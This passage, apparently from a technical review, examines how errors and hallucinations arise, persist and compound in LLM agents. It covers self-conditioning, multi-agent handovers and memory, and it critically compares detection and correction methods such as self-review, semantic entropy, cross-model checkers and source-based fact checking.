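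Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's report writer excerpts from the original pages instead of research notes, which had mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the overall quality score hardly changed. Telling the writer not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. Each of these averages has a standard error of three to four points, so the improvements are less certain than the researchers suggest by calling them substantial.

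Changing the model that writes the final text can have a larger effect than changing its instructions. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) examined systems in which several model calls draft an answer and another merges the drafts into the final text. When the drafts were kept the same, replacing Llama 3.2 3B with GPT-5.4 mini as the merging model cut factual contradictions from 0.148 to 0.044 per claim. Adding more drafting agents made almost no difference.

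This result separates writing from knowledge less cleanly than the experiment with Luna and Sonnet did. GPT-5.4 mini presumably knows more medicine than a model with 3 billion parameters, so it may have both merged the drafts more carefully and corrected their false statements from memory. The experiment does show that errors in the drafts need not reach the final answer. Showing how much of the improvement required a better model would take a third condition, in which the original model merges the drafts under a stricter procedure.

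In one such procedure, the model that writes the prose does not choose the claims. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) describes a system for statistical reports in which a program first fixes each claim's source, numbers, direction and permitted strength. The program then prints the numerical results directly, and the language model writes only short connecting paragraphs. This would prevent a model from replacing a date on the page with one from memory, but a false number in the records the program starts from would still reach the report.

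## How an early error affects later steps

A false number in an agent's notes stays in the context until something removes it, and every later step can use it. The damage depends on how often the agent corrects such errors and whether one error makes another more likely.

### Compounding and repair

In the simplest model, each step is right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance that $n$ steps all succeed is then $p^n$. It falls to a success rate $s$ after

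$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For $s = 0.5$ that is about 69 steps at $p = 0.99$ and 693 at $p = 0.999$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. They offer it only as an illustration, because it assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself.

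Repair is easy to add. Suppose that an agent with no error in its work makes one with probability $e$ at each step, and that an agent with an error repairs it with probability $r$. If $x$ is the long-run share of steps in error, then as many steps must enter that state as leave it, so $(1-x)e = xr$ and

$$x = \frac{e}{e+r}.$$

With $e = 0.02$ and $r = 0.2$, the share is $0.02/0.22$, or about 9%, and the average error lasts five steps. Without repair, the agent would have an 87% chance of being in error after 100 steps. The formula suits errors that an agent can undo, such as opening the wrong page, but not errors it can't undo, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

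*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 trajectories of agents using websites and desktop programs. Two language models labelled the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors without outside help, often within a few steps. One agent, looking for flights, typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed one step later and had reopened the airline's site three steps after that. In 172 of the repairs, the agent never visibly recognised its error but carried on until the problem was gone.

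On desktop tasks, the three models tested repaired between 46% and 66% of their errors. GPT-5 repaired 33% of its errors on web tasks, but the records of those tasks had no screenshots, so the researchers may have been unable to confirm some repairs.

A constant repair rate doesn't describe these results well. At $r = 0.2$, only about 1% of errors would last 20 steps, yet almost half lasted until the trajectory ended. Unless most of those errors came near the end, agents must repair some errors quickly and never repair others. If half of all errors are permanent and $e = 0.02$, permanent errors occur at a rate of 0.01 per step, and the agent again has a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps without one. False beliefs may often be among the permanent errors, because a false sentence in the notes may give the agent no sign that anything is wrong, whereas text typed into the wrong field shows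 on the screen.

Both formulas also treat the chance of a new error as constant, but in real agents an error already in the context can make the next one more likely.

### Defending a wrong first answer

A model can invent a false fact to support a false answer it has already given. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a particular state and attended a particular college, and whether a list of 12 one-way flights connects two cities.

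GPT-4 began 96% of its replies with "Yes" or "No". Theory suggests that models of this type can't reliably solve the prime and flight problems in the single step it takes to produce one word, so that first word is partly a guess. GPT-4 then writes an explanation to fit that answer. For example, it answered that 10,733 is not prime because it equals 3 × 3,577. In a new session, it correctly answered that 10,733 is not divisible by 3.

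They repeated this check for the wrong answers in all three sets. The figures are averages over the sets.

| Model | Questions answered wrongly | False supporting claims rejected in a new session |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 87% |
| Llama 2 70B | 67% | 94% |

The prime numbers are the weakest part of this evidence. Every number in the set was prime, so a model that merely tended to answer "no" would get the original question wrong and then correctly deny every proposed factor. GPT-4 may well have had this tendency, because in a rerun in March 2024 it denied that 494 of the 500 numbers were prime. The flight questions don't have this problem, since the wrong answer there is "yes" and the right verdict on the faulty flight is "no". GPT-4 got 442 of the 500 flight questions wrong and rejected its own route in 417 of those cases.

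Prompting the models to reason first, by adding "Let's think step by step", cut GPT-4's average error rate from 83% to 4% and GPT-3.5's from 60% to 9%, though Llama 2 did not improve. When each question combined three problems, the two OpenAI models were wrong more than half the time even with this prompt. These models are now obsolete, and current ones usually reason before they answer, so the error rates no longer apply. But an agent can still commit to a claim too early, for example by writing in its first thought that Apple designed the remote for Apple TV.

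Snowballing also complicates the test for inherited errors. The base model produced the false factor of 10,733, but the error didn't come from its parametric knowledge, since the same model got the fact right when asked separately. Researchers who compared the model's correct closed-book answer with the agent's wrong one might attribute the error to the tools or the harness.

### Errors that lead to unrelated errors

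In the snowballing experiment, the second false statement supports the first. Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier errors also make a model worse at steps that don't depend on them. They gave models a dictionary that matched common words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The dictionary and the instructions were in the context, so neither missing knowledge nor bad planning could explain a mistake.

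The researchers scored each addition separately. If the total should be 40 but the model has written 45, and the next word is worth 7, then an answer of 52 counts as a correct turn even though the total should be 47. Answering 53 counts as a new error. This scoring distinguishes self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors after reading its earlier ones, from error propagation, in which it carries a wrong number forward.

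All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

To test whether a longer context could explain this decline without self-conditioning, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models (over 200 billion parameters) were still nearly perfect, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Greater size had largely solved the problem of length but not the sensitivity to errors. The researchers suggest that this sensitivity is a side effect of learning to predict text, since the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

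Models trained to reason did not show the effect. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is encouraging, but it applies only partly to agents. The software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so they had presumably recomputed the sum from all the words. An agent can easily recompute a sum, but it can't repeat a hundred web searches at every step, so at some point it has to rely on what it wrote before.

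The other remedies tested had similar limits. Asking models to check their previous total helped some of them at first, but it used up the context sooner and introduced new arithmetic errors. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context worked better because this task requires only the latest total, but most agents need information from much earlier.

Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed trajectories from real agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on their own mistakes. They found something resembling self-conditioning in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These figures are much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because an agent may repeat a bad search when it has no better idea, and the researchers could not rerun the trajectories without the first error.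 Self-conditioning may also account for part of the rise in hallucination over three turns in *HalluHard*.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how often newer models solved individual spatial puzzles with and without two earlier wrong answers in the context. For GPT-4.1, success on a puzzle without the wrong answers hardly predicted success with them (the rank correlation was 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the wrong answers could also affect puzzles it normally solved. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, success without the wrong answers predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.52. These correlations don't measure how far accuracy fell.

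*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) cites a model of repeated attempts, fitted to results from SWE-bench Verified, in which the error rate is 7.1 times as high when an earlier failure has contaminated the context. If the normal rate is 2% per step, an agent with a clean context has an 82% chance of completing ten more steps without an error. After a failure, the rate rises to 14.2% and the chance falls to 22%. Treating retries as independent overestimates the chance of at least one success in three attempts by 17.4 percentage points.

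### Errors that remain outside the context

Deleting or correcting the mistakes in an agent's history is an obvious remedy for self-conditioning, but it can backfire if a mistake has also changed something outside the context. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this with a task in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. They stopped agents at 319 points, each after an agent had stored a wrong value. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from each point with different versions of the history.

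The main measure was the share of the next two or three unsolved slots that held the right value at the end. When the new agent saw the original history, it got 50% of them right. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history so that the first agent appeared to have stored the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one. The share fell to 44%. In a third, they left the mistake visible and added a truthful note that identified it and gave the correct value. The share rose to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length with no information about the task.

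The rewritten history and the truthful note both contained the correct value, so the agents weren't just copying any answer they could see. One likely explanation is that the rewritten history made the slot look finished. The note also came from a user instead of the agent, which may have given it more weight. 71% of the attempts reached the 24-step limit, so some agents might have recovered with more steps.

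A second experiment used agents that operate everyday apps through code. It changed both the record and the actual state of the database. After one agent tried to write to the database, the next agent saw a message that the write had succeeded or failed. The table gives the percentage of whole tasks completed.

| Actual state | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The write had not happened | 28 | 45 |
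| The write had happened | 49 | 38 |

In both rows, agents did better with the true message. A false report of success lowered performance by 17 points, and a false report of failure by 11.

The researchers created these mismatches deliberately, but similar ones also occur on their own. Of 1,074 grid tasks that agents had declared finished in the earlier runs, 393 still contained a wrong value that the environment had confirmed storing. The confirmation was accurate, but it meant only that the value was in the grid, not that it was correct.

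### Following errors through research trajectories

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* introduces *DeepHalluBench*, a benchmark that tracks errors in agents that search the web and write reports. It covers agents from Google (Gemini), OpenAI, Perplexity, Alibaba (Qwen) and xAI (Grok), and an open-source one from Salesforce. The researchers chose the 100 tasks for their difficulty. They ran two other agents on 322 candidate questions and kept the 75 that produced the most hallucination. They made the other 25 by changing a detail, such as a date, in an answerable question so that it no longer had an answer. Because the tasks were chosen to be difficult, the error rates will overstate how often these agents go wrong in ordinary use.

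The evaluation software splits each trajectory into factual claims and planned actions and looks for four types of error:

- Grounding errors are claims that no retrieved document supports (fabrication), or that a retrieved document supports but the cited one does not (misattribution).
- Noise-induced errors occur when an agent retrieves relevant evidence and leaves it unused.
- Intent errors are actions that depart from the user's request, or conditions in the request that the agent never addresses. One agent searched for jobs but ignored the condition that they be full-time.
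- Propagation errors are planned actions that build on an earlier hallucinated claim.

The first two columns of figures below are percentages of claims. The third is a score for how badly the agent neglected the best evidence, with 100 the worst possible. The last three are percentages of actions, conditions and actions, respectively.

| Agent | Fabricated | Misattributed | Unused evidence | Off-request actions | Ignored conditions | Propagation |
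|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 27.6 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 31.5 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 39.1 | 3.1 | 18.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 23.5 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | 48.1 | | | |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 9.9 | 2.2 | 28.5 | 0.9 |

Fabrication was common, at 10% to 15% of claims, while only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions built on earlier hallucinations. But the second figure leaves out a lot. It covers only actions, so a false claim that leads to another false claim is counted as fabrication. It also misses any search that an agent skipped because it wrongly treated the question as answered. Finally, it depends on the planning that each company chooses to display, and Grok displays none.

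The trajectories that people checked by hand averaged about 155 actions each, so even a rate of 1.8% would amount to nearly three actions per task. A single misdirected search early on can determine which documents the agent reads afterward.

A separate analysis of only the Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce agents linked false claims to each other. A later error counted as a descendant of an earlier one if it followed logically from the earlier error or was an action that relied on it. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the source errors came in the first third of the trajectory. Salesforce's agent had fewer early source errors, and over 40% of its errors came in the last third.

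Some of this early concentration would appear even if early errors were no more harmful than late ones, because an early error has more steps after it that can build on it. A logical link between two errors also doesn't prove that the first caused the second. A false belief in the base model may produce the same error at step 3 and step 12, and the error at step 12 would have occurred without the earlier one. Researchers would need to remove the first error and rerun the agent from that point to tell whether it caused the second. Working out which step caused a task to fail raises the same difficulty.

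The agents also used fewer passages from later searches than from early ones, even when the later searches returned more relevant documents. This could let an early mistake persist, because the page that would correct it may turn up after the agent has largely stopped using new material. But the decline isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent that has already found what it needs has less use for new passages.

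Agents used evidence more often when it was repeated. Among the most relevant quarter of the retrieved material, they ignored 84% of small groups of similar passages and 74% of large ones. This could favour myths that many websites repeat. Part of the difference comes from the measure, though, because a group counted as used if the agent used any passage in it, and large groups have more passages.

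In an appendix, the researchers test whether a stronger base model changes these patterns by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent and running it on 20 questions. The share of propagation in the last third hardly changed, from 43.4% to 42.7%, as did the share of evidence use in the first third, from 38.9% to 39.4%. They conclude that the patterns come from the agent's workflow and not from a particular model. That is plausible for timing, but the appendix doesn't report how many errors each model made, and GPT-5 could have made half as many with the same timing. The test therefore has little bearing on whether a better base model passes fewer false beliefs to the agent.

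Google's agent recognised none of the benchmark's unanswerable questions as unanswerable. Salesforce's agent recognised 80% of them but got none of the 25 answerable questions right. OpenAI's agent scored 28% on each kind. The researchers asked each question twice and counted it as correct if either reply was correct. When a final answer was wrong, the earliest serious error was usually a fabricated claim in one of the agent's intermediate summaries, according to a language model that reviewed the trajectories.

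The part of the software that verifies claims matched the human labels on 95.2% of FEVER claims and 87.3% of claims in a scientific test set. Evidence for the other parts is weaker. Two annotators checked 20 trajectories, and the researchers used their corrections to revise the software over three rounds. The share of items with discrepancies fell from 71% to about 4%, but this was measured on the same 20 trajectories, so the software may do worse on new ones.

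### Passing errors from one agent to another

Some systems divide a task among several agents, each of which works on the previous one's text. At each handover, the next agent may catch an error or build on it, and two studies of such chains appear to reach opposite conclusions.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that write financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose and a reviewer checks the prose for consistency. After the first stage, a program altered 346 figures across 140 questions. For example, it might change Boeing's cost of goods sold from 63.1 to 71.2 billion dollars. The analyst then calculates an increase of 8.3% from the false figure, the writer attributes the rise to supply problems and the reviewer approves the result. Each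 agent receives only the previous agent's text, so the last three cannot look at the filings.

Without sources, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the altered figures in the researcher's output, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's. The rate for a program that compared the text with the correct values also fell, from 91.9% at the start of the chain to 67.1% at the end. Singh and Pawar conclude that each rewrite makes errors harder to detect.

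Part of the fall may simply reflect false figures that the agents dropped along the way. These rates are shares of all 346 errors, including those no longer in the text for a judge to flag. In a version of the chain built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 39% of the false figures were gone from the final report, even though no step had checked for them.

In that second version, 16.2% of the errors survived to the end when there was a check at every handover, compared with 58.4% when there was only a final check and 60.7% with none. The researchers take this as evidence that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The comparison is unfair to the final check, though, because it could only flag errors, while the handover checks also passed corrections to the next agent.

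Singh and Pawar then assume that the checks are independent, the same simplification as in the $p^n$ formula. The three handover checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of errors, and multiplying these rates gives a 10.6% chance of an error escaping all three. In fact 23.1% escaped, more than twice as many. The later checks mostly caught errors that the first had already caught, so adding them helped less than the formula predicts.

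The other study, *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), found that errors became less common along the chain. Two or three models answered the same question in turn, on topics such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. In chains of three, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, on a scale where 0 is best, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. From one agent to the next, the models corrected or weakened 55% of the tracked claims, left 21% of the hallucinations unchanged and made 7% worse. Another 11% of claims disappeared.

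The main comparison can't separate the effect of an agent's position from the effect of its model. The averages for each model match the averages for each position, so GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Llama's answers might have scored better in any position. A smaller test with different orders helps to separate the two effects. GPT-5.3's average fell from 0.418 when it went first to 0.326 and 0.338 in the two orders where it went last, which is a real improvement but smaller than the headline figure. Its accuracy was about 0.79 in both positions, so the loss of accuracy in the main result probably comes mostly from having Llama write the final answer.

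The scoring also favours cautious answers. It compares each claim with a list of reference facts for the topic, and a claim that resembles none of them counts as fully hallucinated. A later agent can therefore improve the score by deleting a true but unusual detail.

These two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Singh and Pawar planted specific false figures that later agents had no way to check, and gave each agent a task that embedded the figure deeper in the text. Jamshidi and colleagues used the models' own errors on well-known topics. Every agent saw the original question and all earlier answers, which it could compare with its own parametric knowledge. In the repair formula, $r$ was probably much higher for the second design because each new agent brought its own information. Giving Singh and Pawar's reviewer access to the filings would test this explanation directly.

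It also suggests that a later model in a chain may remove an earlier model's guess but has no basis for correcting a myth that they all learned in training.

### False conclusions in long-term memory

An error can also outlast the context if the agent writes it to long-term memory. *CALIMEM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that choose training data for other models. In each round, the agent selects a subset of the data, a program trains a model on it, and the agent sees the score. The agent's memory holds evidence, such as past scores, and general claims the agent has drawn from that evidence. The agent reads all of this before every decision.

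In one case, an agent was choosing examples for a model that identifies types of cell. After filtering out low-confidence examples, it tried rebalancing the data so that rare types were better represented. The score fell from 0.860 to 0.853, and the agent recorded that rebalancing doesn't help. The scores were accurate, but the experiment showed only that rebalancing didn't help in combination with that filter, and the difference of 0.007 could have been partly chance. The agent never tried rebalancing again, so it didn't get the evidence that would have corrected the claim.

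In another case, an agent recorded that 2,000 was the best number of genes to use after trying only 1,684 and 2,191 as alternatives. Agents almost never correct claims like this, because an agent that believes the claim avoids the experiments that could refute it. By contrast, an agent with a false note about where a mug is will discover the error when it goes to look.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to have the agent predict each score before it sees the result. In their illustration, an agent expects rebalancing to raise the score by 0.01 and it falls by 0.007 instead. The size of the miss prompts the agent to ask why its reasoning was wrong, and it records that rebalancing conflicts with the filter, which leaves other combinations open. (They adapted this illustration from a different run, so it isn't a direct comparison of the two agents on the same step.)

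The false claim about rebalancing can't have come from the base model, but a tendency to generalize from one result may have.

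## Detecting and correcting errors during a task

An agent can correct a false claim during a task if a check reveals it, and some checks add more new information than others. Asking the same model to review its answer adds none. Sampling several answers shows how much they vary. A second model was trained differently, a search can return a source the agent hasn't read, and running a program shows what it does. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for scientific research, similarly ranks tests that a computer can run above scores from a trained model.

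### Why several checkers can miss the same error

Suppose an agent has given 100 wrong answers and each checker misses 30% of them. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, two checkers together miss 9 errors and three miss about 3. Now suppose that 20 of the errors are myths that every checker accepts, and that each checker misses a random 10 of the other 80. Each still misses 30 errors, but two together miss

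$$20 + 80 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^2 = 21.25,$$

and three miss 20.2. However many such checkers the agent uses, 20 errors remain.

Extra checkers also reject correct answers. If each one wrongly rejects 10% of them, independently of the others, and an answer must pass every checker, two checkers reject 19% of correct answers and three reject 27%. In the example with myths, the third checker catches about one more error and rejects another 8% of the correct answers.

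Different models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even after adjusting for whether the models came from the same company. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share errors.

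*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap in errors between language models and another type of judge, the decision model. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and using the vendors' higher-tier models didn't remove the overlap. The researchers couldn't tell whether shared training, unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters caused it.

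### Asking the same model again

In self-correction without outside feedback, a model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, and answers again with the review in its context. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and HotpotQA questions without search. In a second version, a program used the reference answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. The table gives accuracy in percent.

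| Model | Test | First answer | After two reviews | Stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Every score fell after two reviews, because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Using the reference answers prevents the models from changing right answers, but it also gives them extra guesses. CommonSenseQA has five options, so replacing each wrong answer with a random untried option, up to twice, would raise GPT-3.5's score to about 88%, almost as high as the 89.7% it reached with the reference answers. The same objection applies to the gains that Reflexion made with reference answers.

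Having several copies of a model debate the answer didn't solve the problem either. On GSM8K, a debate that used nine responses scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine separate responses scored 88.2%.

Newer models do better, at least on problems where an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several types of task, including SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a formula holds. A solution can be hard to find, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Reviewing its own answers raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6%, and across the models, review removed about two thirds of errors on average. It turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases.

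On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so its score rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%. Some weaker models gained more, but their initial scores were between 10% and 17%. A random guess among five options is right 20% of the time, so a model with such a low score can gain just by changing its answers. These results are weak evidence that the models recognised their mistakes.

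A model may also overlook an error because it is in the model's own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same wrong statement, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's reply. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time in the first case and 28% in the second, its "blind spot" is $1 - 0.28/0.80$, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors.

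But most of the errors in that experiment were planted, and many were easy. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own real mistakes when these were presented as if they came from the user. Reviewing an answer in a fresh context may therefore help a model catch slips but do little to correct its false beliefs.

### Measuring agreement among samples

When a model guesses, its answers tend to vary from one sample to the next. Semantic entropy measures how much those answers differ in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily.

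The method first samples ten answers to the same question. A language model then judges whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question, and a program groups the answers that do. If $p_c$ is the probability of meaning $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

A simpler version, which works almost as well, uses the share of samples in each group for $p_c$.

Suppose an agent samples ten answers about which program the Apple Remote was for, and five give Front Row, three Apple TV and two iTunes. The entropy is $-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) = 1.03$, high enough that the agent should probably search. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers give Front Row in different words, but it is also 0 if all ten give Apple TV, which is wrong.

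Farquhar and colleagues tested this on six models with up to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions. They measured how often a wrong answer had a higher entropy than a right one, a score known as AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.79 on average, compared with 0.69 for a version that treated every wording as a different answer. The method can group answers incorrectly. When one model was asked when a television service was launched, it sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year, and the method treated these as conflicting answers.

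For longer text, the method splits a passage into factual claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and samples new answers to them. It was better at finding errors in short biographies written by GPT-4 than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

The researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't detect consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned in training. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this limit by separating errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the consistent ones. The lower scores follow largely from how they chose the errors, since an answer that never varies has no entropy.

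The frequency of consistent errors matters more. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), about 12% of a small Llama model's hallucinations were identical in all ten samples. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many consistent ones. If this trend holds for current models, checking whether samples agree will catch a shrinking share of their errors.

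### Using a different model

A second model can help if it doesn't make the same factual errors as the first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the open-ended questions to which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found a much higher rate, 60%, but they used multiple-choice questions with only three wrong options and counted only those that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues included questions that Llama answered correctly in the total.

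A classifier was trained to detect a model's errors from its internal activations and those of a second model as both processed an answer. For consistent errors by Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, adding activations from Qwen2.5-14B raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.83, even though the classifier had been trained on a different set of questions.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 open models as solvers and checkers. They measured each checker's gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers. If the checker also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, then 82% of accepted answers are right ($0.54/(0.54+0.12)$), a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the gain is 3 points.

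Models gained least from checking their own answers and most when the checker came from a different family of models. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or closely related models. Using a checker from a different family helped most in maths and logic, where the checker can follow the steps. Agents that need facts may benefit more from consulting a source than from having another model check their answers.

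### Checking claims against sources

FActScore, introduced in 2023, splits generated biographies into short factual statements and measures the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, from 2024, also splits an answer into separate facts, but it checks each one with several Google searches instead of Wikipedia. A model then judges whether the search snippets support the fact.

A snippet may be enough to check a birthplace but not a claim about the limits of a scientific method. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker called DeepFact-Eval that reads more of each source. It first reads the whole report to put the claim in context, then writes several search queries. It summarises each document it finds, then goes back to the document with more detailed questions to recover anything the summary left out. It then either gives a verdict with reasons or searches again.

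The researchers tested it on 621 claims from research reports, about 60% of which were supported. All the checkers in the table used GPT-4.1. The figures for rejected claims are estimates based on the published precision and recall.

| Checker | Accuracy (%) | Supported claims accepted (%) | Unsupported claims rejected (%) | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9 | 40.6 | about 80 | negligible |
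| GPT-Researcher | 69.1 | 98.9 | about 25 | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4 | 88.2 | about 80 | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3 | 89.0 | about 60 | $0.21 |

A checker that accepted every claim would score about 60%, higher than SAFE. DeepFact-Eval catches about the same share of unsupported claims as SAFE, so nearly all of its advantage comes from raising fewer false alarms. Having DeepFact-Eval check ten claims together roughly doubles the share of unsupported claims it misses, but would cut the cost of checking a 200-claim report from $232 to $42.

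The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval because it helped revise the benchmark's labels. PhD-level specialists working alone correctly judged 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed evidence from three agents, two of which were versions of DeepFact-Eval. On SciFact, an independent set of scientific claims, DeepFact-Eval agreed with the existing labels 84.6% of the time.

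How a checker divides its work also affects whether it repeats the agent's mistakes. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) describes a checker that splits an agent's answer into small questions aimed at likely weaknesses, such as reliance on a secondary source. Without that split, the checker tended to solve the whole task again and could make the same reasoning errors as the agent, even though it could still search the web.

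### Testing the result in the environment

An agent that writes software can find errors by running it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent writes a script that waits for a database to start. When the agent tests it, an error message shows that the script has read the port number as part of the database's name. The agent fixes the mistake and tests the script again.

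Luo and colleagues measured how often this works for ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Language models identified the first point in each attempt at which the agent had a complete solution. A program then recreated the state at that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests. The researchers could then compare the agent's own verdict on its solution with the test results.

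The agents checked 99.5% of their first solutions. They detected 61.4% of the wrong ones and passed 90.3% of the right ones. Even so, only 51.5% of the solutions they passed were right. These averages imply that only about 30% of first solutions were right, so the agents passed many wrong ones even though they detected most of them.

When the agents detected an error, they repaired it 49.4% of the time, though the rate ranged from 24% to 76% across models. Checking was still worthwhile, since accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points from the first solution to the final one. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which already have successors.

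Some wrong solutions may pass because the agent chooses what to test. A test can contain the same mistake as the solution, as with the unit tests that Reflexion's agents wrote.

Training can improve these checks. Luo and colleagues had small Qwen models produce a first solution and a stronger model, GLM-5.2, check and repair it. They then trained the small models only on GLM's checks and repairs. Success on TerminalBench rose by 10 to 17 percentage points. Training on attempts made entirely by GLM helped less, and it cut the smallest model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 62% to 36%. A likely reason is that GLM's own attempts contain few of the mistakes a smaller model needs to learn to correct.

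### Finding the step that went wrong

An agent has to know which step introduced an error to repair a long attempt without starting again. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find that step. They collected 693 trajectories from seven agent frameworks, covering general knowledge, science, maths, everyday assistance and tool use. The agent reached a plausible but wrong result in 443 of these trajectories.

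Let $y(\tau)$ be the result of trajectory $\tau$, $y^*$ the right answer, and $\tau^{(t)}$ the trajectory that would follow if someone corrected step $t$. The responsible step is

$$t^* = \min\{t : y(\tau) \ne y^* \text{ and } y(\tau^{(t)}) = y^*\},$$

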